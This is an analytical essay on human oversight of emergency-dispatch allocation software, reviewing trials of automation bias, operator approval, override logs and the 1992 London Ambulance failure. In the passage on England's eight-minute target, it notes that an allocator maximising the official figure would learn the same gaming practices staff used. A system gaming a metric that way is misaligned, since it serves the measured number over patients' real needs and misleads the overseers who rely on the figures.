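The trained software interrupted people less and got better results, though trust didn't differ significantly and most participants were novices. But Jiang and colleagues measured progress by the area explored. A robot quickly exploring the wrong building would look successful by that measure and probably wouldn't send an alert. These alerts help when a robot is stuck, but they aren't designed to reveal a mismatch between its objective and what the operator intends.

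### Several questions for one person

Deciding when to ask becomes harder when several vehicles need the same operator. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models software agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or submit a question. All the agents ask the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model adds up penalties for delay, searching, notifying the person and answering.

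One of their examples has three tasks. The emergency setting here is invented, but the numbers are theirs:

| Drone | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that one search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, carrying medicine | 4 | 75% |
| B, inspecting a bridge | 1 | 10% |
| C, photographing damage | 0.5 | 0% |

Each search costs 0.01 and each answered question costs 0.10 in total, and the controller is always available. If only A and B need help, the controller should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C also needs help, the controller should answer B first while A searches, at a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If A searches, it will probably find its own answer and leave the controller free for C.

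Ranking questions by urgency alone can therefore be a mistake. But one time in four, A's search fails and the medicine waits another period because the controller was answering a question about a bridge. A service might reasonably refuse that risk and set a hard limit on how long the most urgent question can wait, even though the average outcome would be worse.

Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do may do better by asking a person early, since it can keep working while it waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. In one of their settings, allowing withdrawal cut the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the person had to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a system uses a person's attention.

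One proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other when they share one person. Across 864 small synthetic cases, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. Another test used language-model agents doing procurement tasks and a scripted human. When searches were expensive and the human was rarely available, the policy saved 11% over one that ignored competition for attention. It saved nothing when searches were expensive but the human was always available.

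In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, and no agent ever acts on a guess. Emergency software can't always wait for an answer, because somebody has to decide where the patient goes even if the dispatcher doesn't reply.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) addresses this problem in office software that rescheduled meetings and filled speaking slots for a research group. The first version assigned each decision to either the user or the software and never reassigned it, which failed badly when users didn't respond. The next version planned a sequence of steps in which the software could ask the user, arrange more time, ask somebody else or take the decision back. It ran for more than six months and made many thousands of choices about who should decide.

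The same approach could work for an ambulance whose nearest hospital may have stopped taking patients. The software sends the question to the dispatcher while the crew starts driving along the road that leads to both that hospital and another known to be open. If the dispatcher doesn't answer within two minutes, the software sends the question to the duty manager. If nobody has answered by the time the crew reaches the junction where the routes split, the crew goes to the hospital known to be open. Asking adds almost no delay because the crew keeps moving.

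Users of the office software sometimes wanted to control when it handed decisions to them, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions. In an emergency service, such a rule might forbid the software from ever taking back the decision about whether to leave a casualty once it has handed that decision to an operator.

### Inferring intent and taking orders in plain language

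Operators might have to answer fewer questions if software could infer what they want from what they do. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for studying this in search and rescue. The prototype simulates one drone and one ground vehicle and logs the operator's camera choices, route changes and steering. The researchers sort these records into levels, from physical actions up to goals and the meaning of the situation.

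Maben and colleagues describe one example mission. The operator finds a survivor, speeds towards them, meets debris and backs away. To save time, the operator chooses not to use the drone. After examining the debris, the operator decides that stability matters more than speed and steers carefully round it. Software that had inferred from the drone decision that speed came first would have been wrong moments later. The prototype doesn't yet make such inferences. They plan to add a method that updates the probability of each possible intent as the operator acts.

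Spoken or typed orders are more direct, but the software still has to fill in what they leave out. *UAVGENT* (2026) describes a prototype in which an officer tells simulated drones to search a forest for one missing person. When a drone finds the person, a language model changes the objective from searching to assisting, and all the drones gather around the person. This suits a search for one person, but if two hikers were lost, the same change would end the search before the second was found.

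*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) presents another prototype, which turns a single instruction into a mission for several drones. The drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. This shows that the software can usually carry out a clear order, but not whether a commander could give orders faster or notice errors sooner this way than when placing waypoints by hand. The developers plan a user study to find out.

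*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the language model can decide. The prototype expresses the mission's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, such as "rescue casualties before repairing the tank". The language model proposes steps that fit these rules, and an optimiser assigns the steps to robots. In simulated accidents at a chemical plant, the prototype completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. It took about 30 seconds on average to react to each task, which is fast for planning a rescue but slow for redirecting an ambulance that has just left.

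The operator does more than the paper's phrase "sparse, high-level confirmation" suggests. In the main simulation, one operator supervised 40 robots and made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, about one every five seconds. These inputs seem to matter, since removing human checks in another test lowered the plans' quality score from 9.8 to 5.9. In a study with 18 volunteers, the system cut planning time for the 15 non-specialists from 101 seconds to 48. The paper's abstract reports a 49% fall in physiological stress, but according to the results, that figure comes from a workload questionnaire, and the physiological measures indicate a fall of about 11%.

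A language model can also rewrite the objective function. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) tested this for public health programmes. The model usually picked the right features for a stated preference, but vague wording such as "technically challenged" could lead to a formula that didn't match what the user meant.

Clear instructions can have unwanted effects too. In an experiment in *Balancing Act* (2024), an instruction to favour people with low incomes also reduced the benefit to highly educated people, whom it didn't mention, because income and education were correlated. Before confirming a change, a dispatcher who says "favour the flooded streets" should therefore see which other streets would wait longer.

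*VORTEX* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the reward step by step to balance a stated preference against the original task, without changing the solver. It looks for a balance where neither can improve without harming the other. But many balances can satisfy that condition, so someone still has to choose how much of the original task to give up.

### Defaults, expiry dates and conflicting orders

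The software needs a default for when nobody answers its question, and waiting isn't always the safe choice. A drone that hovers over a river until somebody answers may run out of battery, so its default might be to keep searching until it has just enough charge to fly home. For a scarce drug, the default should be not to give it, because nobody can take it back once a patient has had it. The service should choose these defaults before an emergency and show the operator, next to each question, what the software will do without an answer and when.

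Temporary changes also need an end. Merritt and colleagues' drone prototype has a component that stores delayed and repeated orders, such as returning all drones to base at 18:00. Such an order can outlast its purpose if the search runs late. The care-home standby could end when the power returns or after two hours, whichever comes first, with a reminder ten minutes before the time limit. If the power were still off by then, the batteries would be running out, so the dispatcher would need to extend the standby or move the residents.

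The software should store a temporary change separately from the permanent setting. Suppose a dispatcher raises a weight from 3 to 10 for one night, and the medical director changes the permanent value to 5 before morning. When the night's change expires, the weight should become 5. Software that restores the old number would set it to 3 and undo the director's decision without warning.

Orders can also conflict. While the dispatcher holds an ambulance near the care home, the commander at a motorway crash may ask for every free ambulance. The software should apply the hard limits first and then follow the person with authority over that decision under the statement of intent, rather than whoever gave the latest order. If two people have equal authority, it could keep the current assignment for a few seconds, show both of them the conflict and name a third person to settle it.

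A change may also fail to reach every vehicle. The drones in Clare and colleagues' system can continue their plans after losing contact with the operator, which is useful in a storm but means they may be following old priorities. The screen should therefore show which vehicles have confirmed a new order and which are still working from the last one they received.

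## Testing operators and allocator together under time pressure

A dispatcher can redirect an allocator only after noticing that it needs redirecting. Even a competent dispatcher and a well-specified allocator can make worse choices together than either would alone, because the dispatcher has only seconds to decide whether to follow the software. Replays and interviews can't show how well dispatchers make that decision, so a service has to test dispatchers and software together under realistic time pressure and measure the results.

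### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias usually means accepting a bad recommendation, but it also includes missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. The opposite error is rejecting good advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls the goal trust calibration, which means checking advice as closely as its accuracy warrants.

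Either error can hide an objective gap. Suppose an allocator holds ambulances in reserve more often than dispatchers would like. If the dispatchers still accept 97% of its choices, a manager reading the log will probably conclude that the software does what the dispatchers want. If they dislike the software and reject a third of its choices, the few rejections caused by the gap are hard to pick out. The manager may then order more training even though the formula needs changing.

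Having a person approve every choice can even increase the number of bad ones. Say 50 of an allocator's 1,000 choices go against operator intent. An operator stops 40 of them, which sounds impressive, but also replaces one in ten of the 950 good choices with something worse. The service ends up with $10 + 95 = 105$ bad choices instead of 50. If a share $e$ of choices is bad, and the operator rejects bad ones with probability $c$ and good ones with probability $f$, approval reduces the number of bad choices only if

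$$c\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

With $e$ at 5%, the operator has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a bad choice as a good one. This assumes that the operator always replaces a bad choice with a good one, and that all bad choices do equal harm. An operator who prevents a few disasters but causes many trivial delays may still be well worth having, so a trial should also record how bad each choice was.

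### Designing the trial

A sound trial compares operators alone, the allocator alone and both together on the same kinds of cases. Before the trial, a panel uses the service's statement of intent to decide which choices are acceptable in each case. The cases should include some where the allocator is right, some where it has incorrect information, and some where its information is correct and it follows its objective but goes against intent. For example, an operator might have heard on the radio that a bridge is closed while the allocator still routes ambulances over it. Or the allocator might have every fact right and still keep the nearest ambulance in reserve while a man in cardiac arrest waits for a more distant one.

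The invented results below give the share of acceptable choices and show why the trial should report these cases separately.

| Allocator's choice | Share of cases | Operators alone | Allocator alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 85% | 100% | 96% |
| Wrong on the facts | 10% | 70% | 0% | 45% |
| Against intent | 10% | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| All cases | 100% | 83% | 80% | 84.3% |

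Together, the operators and the allocator do slightly better overall than either does alone, and a supplier could truthfully advertise this. But in cases where the objective is wrong, the operators make an acceptable choice 80% of the time without the allocator and only 30% of the time with it.

Bad recommendations should be about as rare in the trial as they would be in service, because operators who see one every few minutes become suspicious. Trials therefore need many participants. If 5% of recommendations are bad, a session of 40 cases contains two, so collecting 100 responses to bad recommendations takes 50 participants. A trial with fewer participants can include a higher proportion of bad recommendations, but it will probably make operators look more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift.

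The workload should be realistic too, with calls waiting, radio traffic and the time limit operators would face. Repeating some cases with more time shows how much harm the limit does. Participants also need enough practice beforehand. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure*, found that people did better in their second scenario, whichever scenario came second, and suspected the training had been too short.

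Participants can also undermine the random assignment. Spangler and colleagues, who ran the Swedish trial of ranking low-priority patients, expected some dispatchers to repeat a comparison if the software hid its ranking the first time. They programmed the system to keep repeated comparisons of the same patients in the same group. Even so, 969 comparisons were in the group where dispatchers saw the ranking and 876 were in the other, and the researchers suspect repeated attempts may explain the imbalance.

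To measure how far advice moves people, researchers can ask for a judgement before and after giving it. Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, did this with 49 members of the public, who rated the urgency of patients' symptoms from 0 to 100. They calculated the *weight of advice* as

$$\frac{|\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}|}$$

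Someone who first estimates 40, then changes to 60 after the software suggests 80, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Less confident participants gave the advice more weight. In allocation, where people choose between vehicles, researchers can count how often participants switch to the software's choice and check whether each switch was an improvement. But asking for a first judgement takes time and may make people think harder, so some participants should get the advice immediately, as they would at work.

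The trial should mainly measure how many bad recommendations operators accept, how many good ones they reject, how long they take and the expected effect on patients. It should also record what operators neglect meanwhile, such as unanswered calls. Trust ratings are a poor substitute, since the triage studies where a closer match raised trust did not show that patients would do better.

### Two randomised trials in dispatch centres

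Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested recognition rather than allocation in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. In Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded it silently. Dispatchers were instructed either to ignore the alert or to heed it by immediately sending an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle.

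The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests (93.1%) where they saw the alert and 304 of the 336 (90.5%) where they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Average recognition time was about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert appeared after about 1.4 minutes. Dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of calls where they saw the alert and 61.9% of calls where they didn't, which was also not a significant difference.

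The trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit from the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a ten-point difference, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. The calls in the trial were also easier than average. Across all the arrests in calls the software processed, dispatchers recognised only 77.5%, while the software detected 85.0%.

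In 22 calls, dispatchers saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving them more training to improve compliance, but the dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, because more than four in five alerts were false. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have identified another 54 arrests but sent 1,519 extra full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. A service might accept that ratio when it has vehicles to spare but consider it far too high on a busy night. Choosing the alert threshold is therefore a value judgement, and dispatchers who ignore alerts may be weighing missed arrests against unnecessary responses differently.

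The trial left out false alerts and arrests that the software missed. It therefore can't show whether false alerts distracted dispatchers from other work, or whether the absence of an alert made them less likely to suspect an arrest.

The Swedish trial tested allocation, because dispatchers had to choose which patient would get the next free ambulance. Seeing the software's ranking helped them send it to the patient with the worst vital signs, which they did in 68.3% of cases. Always following the ranking would have raised this to 72.2%.

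Dispatchers saw the ranking and chose a different patient in 19.1% of cases, and those cases account for this whole 3.9-point gap. In them, the dispatcher's patient had the worst vital signs about 20 percentage points less often than the software's patient ($3.9 / 0.191 \approx 20$). Some overrides may have been sensible for reasons that vital signs don't capture, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people override the software mainly when it is wrong.

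The ranking also seems to have made decisions faster. The median time from comparing the patients to sending an ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. Spangler and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and they don't report whether dispatchers and nurses skipped part of their discussion or agreed sooner. For low-priority patients who had waited about half an hour, the faster decision itself made little difference.

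Asking people only about uncertain cases could make better use of their attention. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following the software when its confidence was high, and keeping the dispatchers' choices otherwise, would have achieved 71.8%, almost as much as always following the software. The dispatchers had also seen the ranking in the uncertain cases and usually followed it, so the estimate doesn't show how well they would have done unaided. The marker showed confidence in the risk prediction, so it may give no warning when the prediction is accurate but the objective is wrong.

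### A planner that gives orders to rescue teams

Ramchurn and colleagues, in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, tested allocation in 30-minute outdoor exercises. In each, eight players acted as rescuers, running to collect 16 targets before an imaginary radioactive cloud covered them. Each target needed two people with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter. Planning software paired the players and sent tasks to their phones, where they could reject a task with a tap. A member of the research team at headquarters could watch the cloud and send messages.

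The 24 participants were mostly students. The group without the planner rescued eight targets, and the two groups with it rescued 12 and 11. The players' average health score, which fell with exposure to radiation, was 40 without the planner and 91 and 72 with it. Only one group played without the planner, so the difference could partly reflect a weaker or less lucky group.

The reasons players refused tasks may be more useful to know than the number of targets they rescued. Players explicitly rejected 11 tasks, all of which would have split an existing team or paired a player with somebody further away. Suggested partners were 86 metres apart on average in rejected tasks and 12 metres apart in accepted ones. The planner's formula favoured rescuing many targets with little travel, but it left out the time and argument involved in breaking up a team. To the extent that players valued staying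 together for its own sake, the planner's objective omitted something they wanted; otherwise, the planner lacked information about how long tasks take.

Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, give a fuller account of what appear to be the same two sessions with the planner. Players followed 91% of orders that kept a team together, 50% of those that formed new teams after a task and 22% of those that interrupted a task. When one player received a new order mid-task, a teammate asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?"

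The researchers then gave headquarters a stronger role in two further sessions, where people there had to approve each assignment and could edit it before players saw it. Players accepted 77% of the approved assignments, up from 47% when the planner instructed them directly, and completed 72%, up from 42%. But they rescued about the same share of targets, 28 of 40 (70%) compared with 23 of 32 (72%) before. The phone display had also improved between the versions, so approval may not fully explain the higher acceptance.

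Overriding the planner helped in one session and hurt in another. In one of the earlier sessions, the planner calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the rescuers could, but headquarters sent them anyway. They rescued the target because they could run faster than the planner had estimated. In a later session, a person at headquarters called the planner's choices "stupid" and replaced three of the four with targets near the cloud. Two players "died", and the players completed only one of the three tasks.

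Headquarters also sometimes approved assignments too quickly and without discussion, and teams broke up unnecessarily. In another case, the planner gave two players a new task because they had not tapped "accept" for their current one, though they were already walking to it. The person at headquarters noticed, kept the original task and asked for a new plan. Having a person approve each assignment helped here because that person could see where the players were going and had time to think about what it meant.

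### What happens when time runs out

Boussemart and colleagues asked sixteen participants, mostly students, to assign missiles to military missions under a deadline, with too few missiles to cover every mission. Participants could make the matches by hand or ask software for a plan. The software's plans always met the hard limits, but they accounted for few other aims and usually weren't the best available.

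Each person completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. Participants had twice the odds of using the software more often in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance didn't differ significantly between the scenarios. Extra help from the software may have compensated for the lost time, or 16 people may have been too few to reveal a decline.

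Some participants refused to use the software because they knew its plans weren't optimal, and it seemed to the researchers that the change of orders affected these people most. Several realised afterwards that they should have asked for help but had been too pressured to think of it. The best performer in the rushed scenario accepted the software's plan as good enough, then reassigned two missiles. One person's success is weak evidence, but starting from the software's plan and correcting what matters most seems a sensible use of 90 seconds, provided the operator knows which aims the software has neglected.

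*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged pathology images with help from AI. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but people gave the AI's advice more weight, and their performance when they followed wrong advice fell by more than time pressure alone would explain.

A study from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory suggests that people may also accept help most readily when they have the least attention for checking it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked seventeen Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, to each complete four simulated flying trials of about five minutes. The aviators had to track a target, monitor systems, handle communications and manage resources at the same time, and could hand any of these tasks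 to automation. The software also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped.

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of time the aviators used automation was associated with a task score about 1.06 points higher (p < 0.001), but use had no significant relationship with perceived workload (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues conclude that automation improved performance. This is plausible, but the aviators chose when to use it, so part of the relationship could come from when and where they did. The researchers suggest that workload stayed high because the aviators kept monitoring the automation. If so, a service that introduces an allocator may get better decisions without freeing its dispatchers to do much else.

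The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90% accurate, though at 70% it was wrong three times as often. Their stated trust in the automation didn't predict how much they used it. A short trial gives people little chance to learn how reliable a system is, but so does a dispatcher's first night with a new allocator.

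### Language models and professionals

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which, according to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group got advice without errors, and the researchers inserted clinically important mistakes into the other group's advice. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

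A study of injured children comes closer to allocation. A language model read transcripts of ambulance crews' calls to a hospital, summarised the injuries and recommended how large a trauma response to prepare. Doctors could accept, change or override the recommendation. HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of EMS Calls Aids Pediatric Trauma Decision-Making* reports that the evaluation, published in June 2026, covered 133 emergency-department cases. Senior author Peter Kim says in ICT&health's *AI helps trauma teams make faster triage decisions* that such models can "match or slightly exceed human accuracy" and help doctors make better decisions when combined with their own assessment.

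That is encouraging, but the researchers only envision real-time use during calls. The study also concerned how much help to prepare for one patient, which is easier than deciding who must wait. In their review of AI in dispatch, Lee and colleagues call for prospective evaluation in real settings before routine use. There is still very little published evidence from professionals on language models that choose between patients or vehicles under time pressure.

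### When a human approves each choice

Human approval protects intent best when the operator has information the software lacks and has time to use it. A dispatcher who has just heard that a bridge is closed can reject the route in a second or two. A gap between the software's objective and the operator's intent is harder to catch, because the facts on the screen are correct and the choice looks reasonable. The dispatcher has to think of an alternative, compare it with the recommendation and decide that the software's priorities are wrong while talking to a caller.

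Approval therefore seems a weak safeguard against a wrong objective when operators have only seconds to decide, though it can still catch obvious factual errors. Experience may not solve this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits as a case study and finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends standards for how well users must understand a system. Such standards would help dispatchers learn what an allocator ignores, but wouldn't give them more time during a call.

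A service can settle more of the difficult choices in advance by programming the software to block forbidden outcomes, so it doesn't rely on dispatchers to reject every violation. The software can then ask for approval mainly when aims conflict or important information is missing. For example, it could send the nearest ambulance immediately and ask the dispatcher only about choices that would make a patient wait longer to keep other areas covered.

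A service could test how much protection operator approval gives by hiding ten choices that go against intent among several hundred ordinary ones in simulated shifts. If operators stop only three of the ten, approval gives little protection. Even if they stop all ten, the true rate at which they miss such choices could be as high as 26%, so the service would need to test more cases before relying on approval for choices that could kill somebody.

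The person who clicks "approve" may be blamed for a choice they had no real chance to assess. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems involving automation and accountability, and asks interface designers to consider them. If a service gives dispatchers five seconds to check a choice when its own trial shows that checking takes twenty, the people who set that limit should share responsibility for the errors dispatchers miss.

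## Running, reviewing and disclosing the allocator in service

A trial lasts weeks, but a service may then run an allocator for years while its roads, crews, hospitals and official targets change. Few services have published what happened after they switched one on.

### Twelve weeks in Flevoland

In late 2015, the ambulance service of Flevoland, a Dutch region with 14 ambulances by day, piloted software that advised dispatchers where to move idle ambulances (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018, *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness*). The software showed an arrow on the screen from an ambulance to a base, and the dispatcher decided whether to send the ambulance there.

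The researchers alternated two methods in three-week blocks. The first, which measures coverage much as the Utrecht dispatch method does, keeps several ambulances near the cities and covers the countryside only when enough are idle. The second is based on how long the quickest ambulance would take to reach each postal district, which spreads the fleet more widely.

Neither method was fit for a dispatch centre as published. In theory, every crew that finishes a job gets an instruction about where to go next, but each shift has a home base and entering an instruction takes a dispatcher time. So the researchers made the home base the default, and an arrow appeared only when the software proposed a different destination. They also barred moves to bases where a night crew was asleep. The software could split a long move in two, with one ambulance driving from A to B while another drove from B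 to C, but only if this got the fleet into position at least ten minutes sooner.

Another change came after crews said they were being moved too often. In the first block, dispatchers had followed every proposal and made 480 moves, when about 420 would have been normal. The objective function valued coverage but did not count the disturbance to crews. The researchers then set a minimum benefit below which the system showed no arrow for a proposed move. Moves fell so far that some crews asked whether the pilot had ended early.

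| Three-week period | Urgent calls reached within 15 min | Urgent calls | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earlier in 2015 | 94.4% | 579 | 422 |
| First method | 97.2% | 596 | 480 |
| Second method | 97.3% | 619 | 353 |
| First method, revised | 96.0% | 668 | 360 |
| Second method, revised | 96.8% | 682 | 328 |

Across the four blocks, about 3.2% of urgent calls got a late response, compared with 5.6% earlier in the year. That is roughly 60 fewer late arrivals in 12 weeks, which is too many to be chance. The software may not have prevented all of them, because the pilot had no comparison group. The region's punctuality had already risen from 92% in 2010 to 94% in 2014 without the software, and the crews were on strike during the last three blocks. Two of the researchers later co-founded a company in the field. But the number of calls grew while the fleet did not, and the service made no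 other operational changes that year. The software probably helped, but nobody can now work out by how much.

The two methods treat urban and rural areas differently, yet their punctuality figures are almost the same. The study doesn't break down late arrivals by place, so a service choosing between the methods can't tell from these results who waits longer under each.

It's also hard to say how often dispatchers followed the proposals, because van Buuren and colleagues don't count the ones that dispatchers ignored. Dispatchers had to follow a proposal unless they had information the system lacked, such as that a shift was about to end. Whenever they moved an ambulance, the move matched the proposal. Some of the ignored proposals must have been wrong in a predictable way, because the software didn't account for the legal rest hours on 16-hour and 24-hour shifts. It also didn't ensure that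 a crew was back at its home base when its shift ended. Dispatchers got round this by sending another crew from the same base.

Some dispatchers disliked the idea at first because they expected the tool to tell them how to do their jobs, but by the end they rated it very good. They reported that the proposals often matched their own thinking, and that when a proposal seemed wrong, they tried it and came to agree with it. They may have learned something, or they may have got used to advice they had to follow, and the pilot provides no way to tell which. The head of the dispatch centre wrote that his staff had gained confidence in the tool and that the service would keep it. The researchers also counted uniformity as a benefit, since the old written table had fixed positions for only the first five ambulances and left the rest to whoever was on duty.

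### London, 1992

The best-known failure of ambulance software began on 26 October 1992, when the London Ambulance Service switched the whole city to a system that tracked vehicles automatically and chose which one to send. Calls backed up, some incidents got more than one ambulance, and other callers waited far too long. The next afternoon, staff went back to choosing vehicles themselves. In the early hours of 4 November the system locked up, and staff returned to paper.

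People often remember this as a computer crash, but the worst trouble came nine days before the crash. The official *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer had not failed in a technical sense and had largely done what its designers intended. The inquiry's findings fall into four groups:

| Where the fault lay | What went wrong |
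|---|---|
| Data | The system needed nearly perfect information on where each vehicle was and what it was doing. Radio black spots and wrong or late button presses meant that it didn't get it. |
| Software | The programs were incomplete and not fully tested. The crash in November came from code that used up a little memory at each dispatch and never released it. |
| Allocation logic | The system sent the nearest vehicle whatever its home station, so crews drifted into districts they didn't know. |
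| Dispatchers' control | On the first day, the service rearranged the control room, removed the paper backup and relied only on the computer's allocations. |

The faults made one another worse. A wrong location led to a wrong dispatch, and each error put another warning message on the dispatchers' screens. The messages piled up faster than staff could deal with them, so the records became even less accurate. Callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the system failed to recognise many of these calls as repeats.

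Only the third row describes an objective gap. The software estimated travel time from a map and ignored a crew's knowledge of the streets, which experienced dispatchers had taken into account. It is impossible to say how much harm this did, because so many locations were wrong that nobody saw the logic work on correct data.

The fourth row probably explains why the other faults did so much damage. Dispatchers who sat together with paper slips could notice and correct bad assignments, but the service ended that arrangement on the day it most needed it. Flevoland kept its old defaults and left each decision with the dispatcher, so a wrong arrow did very little harm. The London inquiry found no case in which a coroner had blamed a death on a late ambulance, although press reports claimed that 20 or 30 Londoners had died because of the delays.

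### England's eight-minute target

A gap can also arise outside the software, when people adapt to the measure they are judged by. For years, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. After the government began publishing ratings and penalising poor performers, reported performance against the target improved markedly.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined how credible the reported improvement in response times was. Records from one service showed a spike of responses just under eight minutes, where accurate records would have tailed off smoothly. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some times to bring them under the limit. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ran from under 10% to over 50%, too wide a range to be explained by differences in how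 ill people were. Some of the improvement was presumably real, since a faster service would also report better times, but the figures alone can't show how much.

The target also distorted dispatch even when nobody falsified anything. A paramedic on a motorcycle stopped the clock, even if the patient needed a hospital and the ambulance came much later. NHS England reported that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment had such a "hidden wait". Services also sent several vehicles to one call and stood down those they didn't need. An allocator that maximised the official figure would have learned the same practices.

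The Ambulance Response Programme tested a replacement on more than 14 million calls. For all but the most urgent, call-takers got up to 240 seconds to find out what was wrong before the clock started, instead of 60. In July 2017 NHS England adopted new standards:

| Category | Average response | Nine in ten within |
|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min |
| 2: emergency | 18 min | 40 min |
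| 3: urgent | none | 120 min |
| 4: less urgent | none | 180 min |

About 8% of calls fall in the first category, whereas about half had come under the eight-minute target. For patients in the other categories who go to hospital, the clock stops only when the vehicle that takes them there reaches them. This removes the incentive to send a motorcycle to someone who needs a stretcher.

The new standards still share a weakness with the Utrecht method, which is that once a call is late, further delay doesn't affect the score. Software that aimed only to meet the third-category standard would serve a patient who had waited 110 minutes before one who had waited more than 120. A service that uses such a standard in its objective function needs a second measure for people who are already late. Its reviewers should also plot response times around every threshold to look for a spike.

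### What a low override rate means

The override log is the main record of disagreement in service. A useful entry includes the recommendation, what the operator did instead, what the screen displayed, the settings in force and a reason. Operators have no time to write a long explanation, so they can give the reason with one tap on a short list: "vehicle not really available", "wrong facts", "wrong priority", "breaks a rule", "other". Flevoland's dispatchers could have tapped "crew must rest", and a few weeks of such entries would have shown which rule to program next. The log should also record recommendations that took effect because nobody answered, since otherwise they look like approvals.

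Managers tend to read a low override rate as good news. Suppose two centres each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes then look at all 20 overrides and at a random 200 of the recommendations that dispatchers accepted. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that reviewers support | 15 | 15 |
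| Bad choices among 200 accepted | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated bad choices among all 980 accepted | 5 | 49 |
| Share of bad choices that dispatchers stopped | 75% | 23% |

In centre A the override rate is low because the allocator is usually right. In centre B dispatchers accept three bad choices for every one they stop, which looks like automation bias. The override logs are identical, so only a sample of accepted choices can distinguish the two centres. The sample has to be fairly large, because finding one bad choice in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%. At that rate, centre A's dispatchers would be stopping only 36% of bad choices.

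Response times offer a clue that is easier to get. If a message takes four seconds to read and dispatchers typically accept it within one, they aren't reading it. A service can also hide the recommendation in a small random share of low-risk cases, as the Swedish trial did, and see how much dispatchers' choices change.

Reviewers should then use the log to calculate the percentage of recommendations overridden for each place and patient group. If operators override 12% in one district and 3% elsewhere, the cause might be a closed bridge missing from the allocator's data, or an objective that lets a village keep losing its only ambulance. With 40 districts and a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, about two districts will stand out by chance even if nothing is wrong, so it makes sense to check whether the same ones stand out in the next quarter.

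Overrides reveal only the errors that dispatchers notice. If the software and the dispatchers both underestimate the urgency of calls from people with strong accents, the dispatchers won't override those recommendations. Reviewers therefore also need to look at the recommendations that dispatchers accepted, and compare waits and later diagnoses between groups of patients. Dispatchers often don't know a patient's first language or disability during the call, so someone has to link the dispatch log to the medical record afterwards.

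### Changes after launch

Any fix can break something else, so after each change the service should replay its test cases, confirm that no forbidden outcome occurs and have operators review the cases where the choice is now different. Changes include a new map, revised priority codes, a hospital that closes at night and an update to a supplier's language model, any of which can alter dispatches while the formula stays the same. A new version also has to run for a long time under a realistic load, with the old one ready to take over. London's memory fault took about three weeks of ordinary running to cause a crash, so no single test case would have exposed it.

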